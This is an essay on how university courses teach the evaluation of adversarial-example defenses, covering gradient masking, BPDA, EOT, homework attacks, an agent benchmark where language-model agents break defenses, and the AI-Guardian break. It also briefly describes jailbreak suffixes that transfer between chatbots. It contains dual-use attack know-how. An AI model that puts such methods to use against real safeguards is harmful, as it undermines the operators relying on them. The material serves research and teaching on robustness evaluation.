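| Northeastern | fall 2025 | no | no | no |
| Harvard | fall 2025 | not a pre-reading | not a pre-reading | not a pre-reading |
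| IST 597 | spring 2026 | no | no | no |
| Swarthmore | fall 2026 | no | no | no |

None of the eleven reading lists that postdate the guideline document includes it as a main reading. (The count includes optional readings except at Syracuse and Harvard.) It appears in the sample only in the reference list of the KAIST slides. The 2020 study also appears once, as an extra paper for whoever presented that week's topic in the CISPA seminar. Instructors may be leaving out the guideline document partly because it introduces no attack or defense of its own, which makes it awkward to present in a seminar built around research results.

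Mądry and colleagues' paper appears on nine of the twelve lists, more than any of the three. Four of those nine leave out the 2018 attack paper, so students in those courses read about the defense that held up but not the study that showed how most of the others failed.

The courses make little use of textbooks. *IST 597* recommends Chen and Hsieh's *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning* and a general book on deep learning, and CISPA's lecture course uses three chapters of Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* for its opening overview. Neither course lists a book for its session on defenses. For people studying alone, Carlini (2018) published a reading list after repeated emails asking how to start. The list covers attacks, then defenses, then attacks again.

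### A story of broken defenses: Virginia, 2018

The University of Virginia's *cs6501* (2018) was a Friday-morning seminar for students who knew either machine learning or security well, but mostly not both. Five of them, as Team Gibbon, wrote up the third meeting in *Class 3*. After introducing distances and datasets, the notes cover four papers in order, starting with defensive distillation, which had excellent reported results; then Carlini and Wagner's attack, which broke it; the 2018 study, which explains many similar failures; and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, a defense that survived.

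The pages on distillation get the mechanism right, including the inflated logits and the attacker's remedy of dividing them by the temperature.

In their notes on the 2018 study, the students define the three forms of obfuscated gradients, pair each with an attack technique, and list four warning signs. They also explain the reasoning behind two of the signs, which matters more than the list because a student who remembers it can work out the tests again for a new defense. The notes end with the researchers' advice to state a specific threat model, make claims that others can test, and evaluate against new attacks that take the defense into account.

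Team Gibbon describes BPDA as replacing a non-differentiable filter with a smooth approximation, but doesn't mention that the real filter must still run in the forward pass. A student who coded the attack from this description could easily use the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, and that version failed completely against PixelDefend.

The notes also mix up the two steps of adversarial training. They present FGSM as the method for the inner maximization and introduce PGD under the outer minimization, whereas Mądry and colleagues use PGD for the inner maximization.

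A third point was accurate when the students wrote it but is now out of date. They used the early version of the study, which gave the count as seven defenses out of eight, and repeated its statement that every defense with obfuscated gradients failed at least one of the tests. Athalye and colleagues later dropped that statement. Anyone who relied on the notes afterwards might conclude that a defense that passed the four tests had no obfuscated gradients.

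These problems don't change the overall story. The two technical slips concern how to run an attack or train a robust model, and a person can retell the story well without being able to do either.

### From "fake" defenses to a routine: KAIST, 2022

Jeong and colleagues tell the same story more dramatically. One slide lists the new defenses of 2018, and the next repeats the list and adds that most of them were "fake" defenses. The following slides sort the seven by type of gradient problem, present BPDA, EOT and reparameterization as "3 simple tricks", and give the final results. They describe BPDA briefly and correctly, saying that the replacement is made "only at backward pass".

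The word "fake" makes the lesson memorable, but it comes with the explanation that these defenses "aim to obfuscate the gradient information". Vakanski also writes that gradient-masking defenses "deliberately hide" the gradient. Most of the designers had no such aim. PixelDefend, for example, came from a theory that adversarial images are improbable, and Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" whether or not the masking was intentional. Describing the masking as deliberate could do some harm, because a student who thinks of it as a trick that other people play has little reason to look for it in a defense they built in good faith on a different idea.

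The KAIST lecture goes on to advise evaluators to run sanity checks, watch for red flags and do their best to show that the defense is real. Earlier slides cover much of the guideline document's material on threat models: the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, Kerckhoffs' principle, and the two ways of measuring robustness. They also explain why these measures are much harder to estimate than ordinary accuracy.

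On the slide after the red flags, Jeong and colleagues introduce AutoAttack and credit it with having "largely reduced" the problem of obfuscated gradients in earlier evaluations. They don't ask students in this part of the lecture to design a new attack around a new defense. A student could reasonably come away with a two-step routine of checking for the warning signs and then running AutoAttack. That routine would have caught many of the bad evaluations of 2018, but it is poorly suited to the detectors in the 2020 study, where researchers first had to work out what a successful attack would have to achieve.

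The description of AutoAttack also contains an error, which recurs in the Idaho slides. Both lectures divide the suite into two white-box and two black-box attacks, and count FAB as black-box. FAB needs gradients, so the Square Attack is the only attack in the suite that can get around a masked gradient.

### Evaluation as the topic: CISPA, 2023

The CISPA seminar came closest to teaching evaluation as its own subject. Its opening topic was "Adversarial Examples & Robustness Evaluation". The seminar assigned everyone Mądry and colleagues and the 2018 attack paper, and suggested the 2020 study and the AutoAttack paper as extra reading for presenters. The four papers cover a defense that withstood attack, a set of diagnoses, thirteen worked examples of adaptive attacks, and an automated baseline.

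The selection is good, but most students could skip the 2020 study, the only one of the four written as a tutorial on designing attacks. According to CISPA's published schedule, a guest presented that first topic, so the enrolled students may have encountered the study only through the guest's talk.

### An entry in a list: Idaho, 2024

In a spring 2024 lecture, Vakanski sorts defenses into three groups: detecting adversarial examples, gradient masking, and robust optimization, which includes adversarial training. The only suggested additional reading is a 2019 survey by Xu and colleagues. A grouping like this makes gradient masking look like one of three options for a designer, whereas in the 2018 study it is a reason to distrust a result.

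Students do hear that these defenses fail. The first slide on gradient masking includes a warning that such methods "cannot eliminate the existence of adversarial examples". The last slide in the group, about thirty slides later, cites the 2018 paper and states that most of these strategies give a false sense of security. That slide gives no figures and doesn't describe how the attacks worked or mention BPDA or EOT.

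The slides in between mostly present the defenses as their designers did. Thermometer encoding "indicates increased robustness", and the input transformations raise accuracy on ImageNet from almost zero to over 60%. The 2018 study had reduced the accuracy of both defenses to 0% when they were used alone. The section on detectors is similar, with about twenty slides on methods followed by one on Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of ten detectors. Vakanski introduces the three attackers from that study, who differ in what they know about the detector. But the weakness given for detection is that it may miss "unknown" attacks, whereas the study defeated the detectors with a familiar attack aimed at a function that included them.

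Fourteen slides cover defensive distillation, but only one line, on the first slide, mentions that it failed. The other slides explain that high temperatures make the network smoother and less sensitive to small changes, and that robustness rises with temperature up to a point. But Carlini and Wagner had found practically no relation between the temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

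One of these slides comes very close to the real explanation. It shows a network with logits of 3, −3 and 1, which become 300, −300 and 100 after training at a temperature of 100. When the temperature returns to 1, the output probabilities are 1, 0 and 0. The top two logits now differ by 200, so the runner-up's probability is about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient disappears with it. Vakanski uses the example to show how distillation works as a defense, but dividing the logits by 100 again would also show students why it fails.

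### A firmer verdict with a misleading example: Waterloo, 2025

Zhang's lecture at Waterloo covers much of the same material as Vakanski's Idaho slides, often in nearly the same words, so the two probably share a source. Vakanski notes that the figure of over 60% for input transformations comes from black-box tests, but Zhang gives the figure without mentioning this.

Zhang's slides also start by listing gradient masking as a category of defense, which would mislead a reader who stopped there. Eight slides cover these methods, and the next, headed "Gradient masking is a false sense of security", says that all of them break down under adaptive attacks. This is clearer than anything in the Idaho lecture, and it comes while students still remember the defenses.

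Zhang's accompanying example is less helpful because it illustrates adaptive attacks with black-box attacks that do not use gradients. Such an attack can be part of an adaptive evaluation, but avoiding gradients doesn't make it adaptive. The 2018 attacks mostly still used gradients, after repairing them. The example is especially unhelpful for the randomized defenses in the lecture because, according to the guideline document, randomness had defeated most gradient-free attacks of the time. A student who tried one, saw it fail and concluded that the defense was sound would make the mistake the slide is about.

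The term returns at the end of the lecture, in a section on adaptive attacks against TRADES, a form of adversarial training that Zhang helped develop. TRADES trains a network to classify the original image correctly and also to give nearly the same output for the perturbed one. The slides follow its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as people submitted new attacks to a public challenge:

| Attack on TRADES | Date | Robust accuracy |
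|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | January 2019 | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | January 2019 | 56.43% |
| FAB | June 2019 | 53.44% |
| MultiTargeted | October 2019 | 53.07% |
| ODI-PGD | February 2020 | 53.01% |
| CAA | December 2020 | 52.94% |
| EWR-PGD | December 2020 | 52.92% |

Several of these are general-purpose attacks that work on any similar network, so "adaptive" here means little more than "newer and stronger". The figures are still very useful for teaching. Fifty times as many steps lowered the accuracy by only 0.18 points, which looks like convergence, but a different kind of attack then lowered it by another 3 points. More steps of the same attack could not have revealed that gap. The table also shows how well a sound defense withstands prolonged attack. Its accuracy fell by less than 4 points in almost two years, while the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training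 had fallen from 80% to 30% in a single study.

### What remains as courses turn to language models

The four reading lists from fall 2025 onward omit the 2018 paper, while six of the eight earlier ones include it. With so few courses, this could be chance, and the newer courses also cover a wider range of topics. Oprea's course at Northeastern, for example, has one session on evasion attacks, with Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack paper as required reading, and about a dozen on language models and agents. One of those dozen covers defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a chatbot to do what its developers trained it to refuse, and in prompt injection an attacker hides instructions in text the model will process. The required paper for that session proposes a defense, and no paper on the schedule is mainly about how to evaluate defenses.

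Vakanski's 2024 lecture ends with attacks that append an optimized string of odd characters to a harmful request. A filter that rejects improbable text stopped them all, and having another chatbot reword the prompts cut their success against Vicuna, an openly available model, from 79% to 5%. Vakanski concludes that detection and preprocessing work better for language models than adversarial training does. But these attacks predated the filter and were not designed to produce natural text. Earlier, the lecture covered ten image detectors that did well until the attacker knew about them.

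Vakanski calls defenses against white-box attacks "less interesting" for language models, arguing that outsiders can't access the internals of current models. But they can access Vicuna's, and Carlini told a Harvard class in 2025 that strings optimized on Vicuna had also worked on GPT-4, an example of the long-known problem of transferability.

That class, part of Barak's course on AI safety, covered adversarial robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injection and the protection of model weights in one afternoon. Ege Cakar, an undergraduate in the course, published a detailed account of it. The pre-readings were two papers on attacking language models, chapters from a security engineering textbook and a report on securing model weights. They contained much of the same reasoning as the texts on evaluating image defenses, though none of those texts was assigned.

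One of the two attack papers found that existing text attacks often failed on models trained to refuse harmful requests, but that brute force could find inputs that succeeded. It warns that "the failure of current attacks should not be seen as proof" of safety. The result matches one of the 2018 warning signs, that brute-force search succeeds where a more sophisticated attack fails.

Barak taught the subject through the history of computer security. The lecture listed systems that had relied on secrecy and failed, including DVD copy protection, a mobile-phone cipher and the master keys for airline luggage. It also quoted an NSA official's advice to assume that the first copy of any device goes to the Kremlin. Barak remarked that many people in AI have yet to absorb this. Students also learned how MD5, a function for fingerprinting files, was broken. It dates from 1991, and researchers found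 a partial weakness in 1993 and a full break in 2004. Many people dismissed the early attacks as academic, but in 2012 investigators discovered malware that had used such a break to forge a Microsoft certificate. Although the example doesn't involve gradients, it shows that a known attack sets only a lower limit on what an attacker can do.

Carlini, the guest lecturer, then argued that current security evaluations in machine learning are ill-defined. Carlini said that a cryptography paper would be rejected without review if it offered as evidence that a few people on Twitter had spent some hours trying and failing to break a cipher. Carlini also reused the 2019 talk's comparison of what different fields count as a break. When a student asked whether a background in traditional security had helped, Carlini answered that none of the technical details had mattered, but that the habit of looking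 for flaws nobody else had foreseen was useful and could be practiced in any field.

If that is right, a course could drop thermometer encoding and BPDA and still teach what matters most. But the Harvard students heard the lesson from someone who had spent years breaking defenses, and few courses can arrange that. Stanford University (2025) had the same guest seven weeks later for a session on jailbreaks and adversarial robustness. A principle such as "assume the attacker knows the system" also leaves out most of the work of evaluating a defense. The test of the noise detector in "The Odds are Odd" followed that principle but still optimized the wrong loss.

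University courses still cover image classifiers. Dartmouth's *COSC 189.40 Topics in Adversarial Machine Learning* concentrates on models that don't generate text or images, and *Seminar in CS*, a fall 2025 course on robust and verifiable AI, has separate sessions on attacks and defenses. *IST 597* assigns three papers on adversarial training for its session on defending models at prediction time, and two later sessions cover proofs of robustness. Students in the course must hand in a page on each week's reading, including the papers' shortcomings.

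Chaganti's Swarthmore seminar spends one week on adversarial examples, and its readings are the FGSM paper and one by Mądry and colleagues. Neither paper explains how other defenses came to look robust when they weren't. But Chaganti asks students to write down each paper's threat model, its assumptions and "one thing you would test", and to bring their notes to the lab. Chaganti also expects them to reproduce a known attack and evaluate a published defense themselves.

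## 2018 to 2026: exercises in which students break a defense

Many instructors also have students run attacks, and the assignments differ mainly in what the students attack. In the easiest, students run a known attack on a model with no defense. In others, they try to fool a hidden model, which may have a light defense, and earn marks for how far its accuracy falls. Only the most demanding assignments give real practice in adaptive evaluation, because students must find out why ordinary attacks fail on a specific defense.

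### Known attacks on undefended models

In May 2025, the OVGU AI Lab at the University of Magdeburg in Germany set an assignment of the easiest kind. Students take an image classifier they have already trained, or a supplied one, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels and take a step along it. The instructors suggest either using the gradient's sign, where changes much above 0.01 or 0.02 per pixel value become easy to see, or rescaling the gradient to a fixed Euclidean length, starting with a length of 0.5 to 1. The two ranges roughly agree for a 32 × 32 color image, which has 3,072 values, because changing every value by 0.01 gives a length of $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.55$, and changing every value by 0.02 gives a length of 1.1.

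The instructors set no accuracy target, but they tell students that the model's outputs should get noticeably worse "or your attack isn't working". That is the right conclusion for an undefended network, where adversarial examples are easy to find. With a defended model, a failed attack could also mean that the defense works, and students who have only attacked undefended models have had no practice in telling the two apart.

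In the second half, students train the model on adversarial examples and measure its accuracy again. The suggested test loop makes new adversarial examples for each batch, so students who rerun it after retraining attack the new model rather than the old one. The instructors also usefully ask whether the defense will work against attacks it wasn't trained on. But they call white-box access "not a particularly realistic scenario" without adding that an evaluator should assume it anyway.

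The University of Idaho's *Adversarial Machine Learning Homework Assignment 3*, from spring 2023, has students test a defended model on adversarial images made for the undefended one. Students first train a network to recognize the painter of a picture, using 3,988 paintings by ten artists. They attack 100 test images with FGSM and PGD, both with a budget of 20/255, and with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Full marks require accuracy below 30% under all three attacks. The students then apply adversarial training with a library function and test the new model on the images from the earlier attacks. For full marks, it must classify over 50% of the FGSM images correctly, or of the PGD images if the student trained with PGD.

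For the new model, those images are only a transfer attack, so a network with masked gradients could pass. Training on FGSM examples with a large budget, which the instructor allows to save time, is a well-known cause of masked gradients. Students could fix the problem by making 100 new images against the retrained model, which the instructor estimates would take 10 to 20 minutes. But the marking scheme discourages this, because a student who does it will probably measure a lower accuracy and could lose marks.

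### Hidden models and a scoreboard

For National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning HW10 Adversarial Attack* (2023), the teaching assistants hid the target model. Students received 200 CIFAR-10 images, 20 from each class, and could change each color value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. They used substitute models from a public collection to build adversarial examples, which they could upload up to five times a day to a website that measured the hidden model's accuracy.

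Each of four accuracy targets was worth half a point on the public scoreboard and half a point on a private one. The report was worth four points and the code two, for a total of ten.

| Target accuracy | Suggested attack | Expected running time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or less | FGSM | 1.5 minutes |
| 50% or less | iterative FGSM on a few substitutes at once | 5 minutes |
| 25% or less | the same on many substitutes, with momentum | 5.5 minutes |
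| 10% or less | the same, with random resizing and padding | 8 minutes |

Momentum carries part of each step's direction over into the next, which helps the attack escape poor local maxima. Random resizing and padding keep the image from overfitting to the substitutes. (The same operation was one of the defenses broken in 2018.)

The hidden model might be an ensemble of ordinary networks or have "some passive defenses", but students did not need to find out which. According to the slides, a good choice of substitutes was enough to reach every target. The exercise is useful training in transfer attacks, but a student stuck at 30% learns only that number. They can't inspect the model to see what is stopping the attack, so the natural response is to try another set of substitutes.

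The scoring rewards the right thing, since marks go up as the model's accuracy goes down. The report includes a weaker question about defenses, worth one point. Students attack a single picture of a dog with FGSM, compress the result as a JPEG and check whether the classifier's answer changes. They then choose from four explanations of why compression "can defend the adversarial attack", and the only plausible one is that it reduces noise. The attack does not account for the compression, so students repeat the kind of test that made JPEG compression look strong before 2018. A follow-up question could ask them to break the compression with BPDA.

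National Taiwan University's *Homework 1* (2024) uses a gray-box setting, in which the attacker knows part of the system. Students attack 500 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, again with a budget of 8. They know that the instructors will choose five models from a named public collection and may add preprocessing defenses, but they don't know which. Half of the ten points depend on the accuracy of the five models, and the other half on a report of up to four pages, graded on novelty, clarity and completeness of evaluation.

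That report makes this a better exercise than the scoreboard alone would. The instructors suggest that students explain why they chose their method and describe their own experiments, for example against popular defenses. To do this well, students have to think about which defenses the instructors might use and practice against those, though they still never see the defense they are attacking.

### One defense, from failed attack to working attack

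SecML-Torch is a Python library for testing the security of machine-learning models. One of its tutorials, *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, takes the student through an attack on k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), the defense whose loss jumps as the image changes.

The notebook loads a trained k-WTA network and five CIFAR-10 images, all of which the network classifies correctly. The attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps of 0.005, although the text above the code gives 50 steps. The student first runs it with Foolbox, a widely used attack library, and the defense appears perfect because robust accuracy stays at 100%.

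Next, the student runs SecML-Torch's own version of PGD with the same settings, and accuracy falls to 60%. This version returns the best point it found, while the Foolbox attack returns the last one. Two of the five images were therefore probably cases of the silent success that Pintor and colleagues had found in several libraries. Both runs use the same defense and budget, so the 40-point difference comes entirely from the attack code.

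The attack still fails on three images. The student plots the loss at every step for each image and sees that the attack isn't really improving its objective. The notebook attributes this to a very noisy loss surface and refers the student to the 2020 study of thirteen defenses to find out what makes this model resist gradient attacks and how the researchers broke it.

The final attack uses the method from that study, estimating the gradient at each step from 300 points within a radius of 0.03 around the image. Robust accuracy falls to 20%, with one image out of five still classified correctly. Over 100 steps, the attack samples about 30,000 points per image, compared with two million in the 2020 study. With a larger sample, it might well succeed on the remaining image too.

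The tutorial calls this attack PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), which could confuse a student who has learned EOT as a way to attack randomized defenses. k-WTA is deterministic, but the attacker samples random points around the image to smooth out the jumps.

Five images are enough to demonstrate an attack, but a student would need many more to refute a claimed accuracy. If the true robust accuracy were 50%, about the figure claimed for k-WTA with adversarial training, there would still be a 19% chance (6 in 32) that at most one of five images would survive the attack.

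The tutorial is an excellent worked example because it keeps the failed attacks in and changes one thing at a time, but it reveals too much to be a good exercise in diagnosis. The introduction states that an adaptive attack has already broken the defense, and the text names gradient obfuscation as the cause before the student has to explain it. The code that runs the final attack is commented out because it is slow, and the notebook displays a saved result instead. A student can therefore reach the end without diagnosing anything or running the attack that worked. An instructor could end the notebook after the loss plot and ask for a written explanation of the noise, along with one experiment that could prove the explanation wrong.

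### The self-study course

In 2020 Carlini and Alexey Kurakin, who had both worked on the guideline document, published a self-study course through Google on evaluating adversarial robustness. Most of the details below about its exercises come from *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which used 24 of the course's defense implementations to test AI agents. These agents are programs in which a language model writes code, runs it, reads the output and tries again.

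The course uses defenses from the research literature, rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible. Students therefore have much less code to read and can spend their time on the flaw. Carlini and colleagues compare the rewritten defenses to capture-the-flag challenges, the puzzles that security professionals solve for practice.

The 24 implementations appear to be twelve defenses in two versions each. In the results for each exercise, their accuracies on unaltered images fall into twelve pairs, eleven of which match to a tenth of a percentage point. Some of the twelve defenses were much harder to break than others. On eight of them, at least one agent reduced the accuracy of at least one version to below 5%. On another, the lowest accuracy any agent achieved was about 10%.

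The remaining three defenses would be good material for discussion. On one, agents built on different models all lowered accuracy only to about 34% or 35%, from 87.5% on unaltered images. The defense may have some real robustness, or the agents may all have made the same mistake, and a student can't tell which from the score. On the other two, no agent reduced accuracy by as much as a fifth in either version.

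### Homework defenses and research defenses

The same benchmark includes 51 implementations of defenses from research papers, which allows a rough comparison between exercises and research defenses. Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers, used automatic filters to reduce them to 1,652 that might describe a defense, and selected by hand 211 that clearly did, had public code and differed from one another. Most of the code failed to run even after a few hours' work, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. They ended up with 46 papers, some with more than one implementation.

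An agent had to produce altered versions of 1,000 images within the usual perturbation limits, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on unaltered images, for example to below 45% for a model that starts at 90%.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published updated scores in the ICML version of the paper that July. The ensemble in the last row combines several agents.

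| Attacker | Paper version | Homework defenses broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

(The March version is inconsistent about the 13%. The text counts six defenses out of 51, which is closer to 12%, and a figure caption counts nine, or 17%.)

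Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to real code, where the flaw may be buried under a thousand unrelated lines. The agents' progress supports this. Each agent worked through four tasks in order: get the defended model to turn an image into class probabilities, make that computation differentiable, run FGSM, and extend it to PGD. The agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first task on 31 of the 51 research defenses, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore came before it had a usable model to attack.

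Sixteen of the 51 defenses used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no agent broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that this old version doesn't have. Excluding those sixteen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of 35 research defenses, or 31%, still well below its 54% on the homework.

Some of the gap, however, comes from the scoring rather than the code. The research set includes a few defenses that work, and the scoring rule counts every sound defense as a failure for the agent. TRADES, the form of adversarial training from the Waterloo lecture, classifies 85.4% of the unaltered images correctly in this benchmark, so an attack has to cut accuracy to less than half that, 42.7%, to succeed. The best public attacks had cut it to about 53%. The best agent cut it to 57.2%, roughly what ordinary PGD achieves, and got no credit. Three other methods that harden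 a model through training ended up at 61% or 62%, and they are probably sound too. Nobody could score 100% on this set, so the scores of 13% and 37% somewhat understate the agents' ability.

The two sets also contain different defenses, so a better test of the effect of messy code would use the same defense twice, once as its designers released it and once rewritten for students.

The agents' later failures are more relevant to teaching. For one defense, an agent used BPDA to get around a non-differentiable step, but the gradient it invented simply returned the sum of the input pixels. The code ran and the gradient was not zero, but it had no connection to what the step did. In other cases, the agents could follow the gradient but it didn't lead to adversarial examples, and they never found the right fix. They could carry out a standard attack but could not work out why it had failed, which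 is the skill the k-WTA tutorial is meant to teach.

Not every research defense was hard to break. The agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of k-WTA itself from 85% to 2%. Attacks on k-WTA had already been published, and the model may have seen them in training. But giving an agent the earlier attack paper did not noticeably improve its success rate, and giving it the defense paper sometimes lowered it. Carlini and colleagues think this is because the agents got stuck on the code before a description of the defense could help them.

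These percentages come from a 2025 language model and do not measure students. A person who has broken twelve clean defenses may apply the method to messy code better than the model did, or may give up when a library is missing. Students can still be expected to do somewhat worse on research code than on the exercises, because each exercise isolates a flaw that the student knows is there. Research code does not isolate flaws, and an evaluator who doesn't know whether one exists must also be able to recognize a defense that has none.

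The scores show that success on homework can be a poor predictor of success on research defenses. In March 2025 the two Claude models ranked in opposite orders on the two sets. Opus 4 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 4 points on the homework but by 17 on the research defenses. A course meant to test whether students can evaluate a new defense should include at least one repository that nobody has cleaned up and allow enough time to get it running.

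### Grading when an agent can do the homework

Attacks by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost an average of about 51 cents per defense, so in March 2025 a student could have used it to attack all 24 homework defenses for around $12 and broken 18 of them. Setting this up would have taken some skill. When the researchers gave three models only the paper and code and asked for an attack, none of the attacks worked, and the four-step plan accounted for most of the improvement. But models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and an instructor should assume that an ordinary coding assistant can now solve most exercises of this kind and break many research defenses.

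This makes the resulting accuracy a weak basis for a grade. The Taiwanese assignment from 2023 gave four of its ten points for reaching accuracy targets, and the one from 2024 gave five. The 2023 rules barred students from sharing code with "any living creatures", which doesn't cover chatbots. A written report is also a weak safeguard now, since the same assistant can write it.

An instructor could still use the four steps to see where a student's understanding stops, if the student has to explain each one in person. The instructor might ask what evidence shows that the stand-in gradient is useful, or what the loss curve would look like if the defense were sound. The instructor could also change one setting and ask the student to predict the result before rerunning the attack, which takes a few minutes.

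Another option is to include a defense that holds. An instructor could give students two models that both keep 50% accuracy under PGD, one adversarially trained and one with masked gradients, and ask them which figure to believe. An agent can run every check the students think of, but none will break the sound model, so the students have to say when they would stop attacking, and why.

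## 2023 to 2026: the evidence on whether the lesson is learned

Searches of the education research turned up no study that tests whether students can evaluate a defense, before or after a course. So nobody knows what share of students learn to do it, or whether lectures, papers or exercises teach it best. The existing studies mostly measure how interested or confident students say they feel. Published defenses give some indirect evidence of what researchers can do, but it is hard to link that evidence to how they were taught.

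### Interest, awareness and confidence

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to this topic. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 12 professionals and gave 15 students two capture-the-flag challenges about machine learning.

The professionals answered a ten-minute online survey. Seven said they kept up with security threats to machine learning, mostly through social media and other online sources, and none mentioned capture-the-flag platforms. The survey asked the eight who had worked with neural networks which attack on these networks they thought most typical. Five chose poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, and only two chose altered inputs, the kind of attack the 2018 study examined.

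Kakkad and colleagues conclude that people with a background in cybersecurity worry more about attacks on machine learning, but their own counts don't support this. Of the seven professionals who had studied cybersecurity, one rated security as extremely relevant to machine learning and six as moderately relevant. Of the five who had not, three chose "extremely relevant". The paper reports a p-value of 0.035, below the usual cutoff of 0.05, but that is only the probability of getting exactly this table by chance. Fisher's exact test, which the team meant to use, adds up the probabilities of all tables at least as unlikely, and the total is 0.07. The same correction changes the p-value for years of security experience from 0.017 to 0.80, and the one for education in privacy from 0.001 to 0.73.

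The 15 students had responded to a call for security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, and 14 had used such platforms before. They had 15 minutes for each challenge. In the first, they typed sentences into a small text classifier, which retrained after every entry, to try to make it recognize six product categories with over 80% confidence. Twelve succeeded. In the second, they tried to poison an imaginary bakery's chatbot so that it would misread orders for one kind of cookie, but none of them managed it.

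The students also rated four statements before and after the session. Afterwards, more of them agreed that these challenges are a good way to learn about machine learning, and more rejected the idea that machine learning and security are unrelated. Their interest in machine learning was high and did not change. Attitudes improved even though every student failed at the only attack, so the ratings are a poor substitute for a test of skill. Neither challenge included a defense whose claims students could check, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a student could evaluate a defense.

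Other studies in security education measure learning in a similar way. Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, taught 22 students to decide whether to install add-ons for AI agents. The add-ons' code was harmless, but their instructions gave the agent risky powers, such as acting without asking the user. Students wrote down a recommendation, ran a security scanner and then revised their answer. Eleven students completed both surveys, and their confidence rose on all four questions. Wen and colleagues cite research showing that people overrate their own security awareness, and a review that found little rigorous evaluation of how cybersecurity is taught in the United States.

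Their activity had students judge someone else's product, which is closer to evaluating a defense than running a known attack is. But all three add-ons carried a risk, so students never had to recognize a safe one.

Surveys given before and after a course also lose respondents between the two. *AI-Cybersecurity Education Through Designing AI-based Cyberharassment Detection Lab* (2024) reports students' ratings of their own understanding of machine learning. In spring 2022, the share who rated it good or proficient rose from 10% to 22%, but the share who reported little or no understanding also rose, from 62% to 78%. The percentages are consistent with 21 respondents before the lab and nine after it, so the change may only reflect which students remained to answer the second survey.

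*Panda or not Panda?* (2023) presents AdvEx, an interactive visualization of adversarial attacks for beginners. Its designers interviewed three learners and three teachers and later evaluated the tool with users. AdvEx is meant to help people understand attacks, but a student could understand them well and still be unable to tell a sound defense from a flawed one.

At least one proposed framework for schools makes adaptive evaluation a goal. In *AI Security Literacy*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) describe a student at the highest technical level as one who "evaluates a defense adaptively" and reports the attack behind any robustness figure. They point out that the distinction between real robustness and obscured gradients appears only in the expert literature, and that no public dataset measures AI security literacy. On their teaching platform for grades 6 to 8, students protect an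 image classifier with a filter and then face an attack modeled on BPDA. They have not collected data on whether students learn from it.

Yocam and colleagues also use "adaptive" loosely in their own demonstration, as the Waterloo lecture did. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, their CIFAR-10 classifiers were 19.7% accurate under FGSM and 8.1% accurate under ten-step PGD. They present this as a classroom version of the finding that apparent robustness collapses under an adaptive attacker, but the classifiers had no defense and PGD is a standard attack. The experiment shows only that a stronger attack finds more adversarial examples.

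The best sign that beginners can learn to break defenses is an anecdote. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) recalls advising four undergraduates who had no experience with adversarial attacks. Together they broke several published defenses in a paper for ICLR 2022, and he wrote none of the experimental code. This shows that novices can do the work under expert guidance, but not how much they could have done without it or whether they could later do it alone.

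### AI-Guardian and Sabre

By 2020, nearly every defense paper in Tramèr and colleagues' sample reported some kind of adaptive attack. Even so, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted papers in 2023 and 2024 with results that no correct evaluation could have produced.

The 2023 defense, AI-Guardian, relies on a secret. The network $f$ is public, and the full system classifies an image as

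$$g(x) = P^{-1}\big[f(M\cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z)\big].$$

The mask $M$ blanks out some pixels, the pattern $Z$ fills them in, and $P$ shuffles the class labels. The defender trains $f$ to give the right label for an ordinary image and the shuffled label for an image with the pattern. If the shuffle sends 7 to 2, the network labels a plain picture of a 7 as "7". With the pattern added, it labels the picture "2", and the system turns that back into "7". An attacker who knows only $f$ might fool it and still fail against the full system. The AI-Guardian paper claimed 98% robustness and argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get the secret.

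The guideline document rules out secrets that an attacker can extract with queries, and Carlini extracted all three parts of this one. A pixel under the mask never affects the output, so he could find the mask by changing one pixel at a time, which takes 785 queries for a 28 × 28 MNIST image. He found the shuffle from the public network alone by measuring how easily small changes turned each digit into each of the others, because training had made the shuffled label the easiest target. He then used gradient descent to find a pattern that reproduced the protected system's outputs. Each step worked perfectly on 100 test models.

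With the secrets recovered, an attack within the claimed budget of 0.25 made the designers' own models assign the attacker's chosen label to 92% of images. This reduced robustness from the claimed 98% to 8%. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under Carlini's direction. He said he chose AI-Guardian because a leading conference had accepted it and because it was "obviously insecure".

A reader could have seen this from the paper's own results. The same is true of Sabre, the 2024 defense that was broken by a one-line correction. The blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) explains how to spot such errors without knowing how a defense works. All budgets in the table are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

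| Defense | Published result | Result of a working attack |
|---|---|---|
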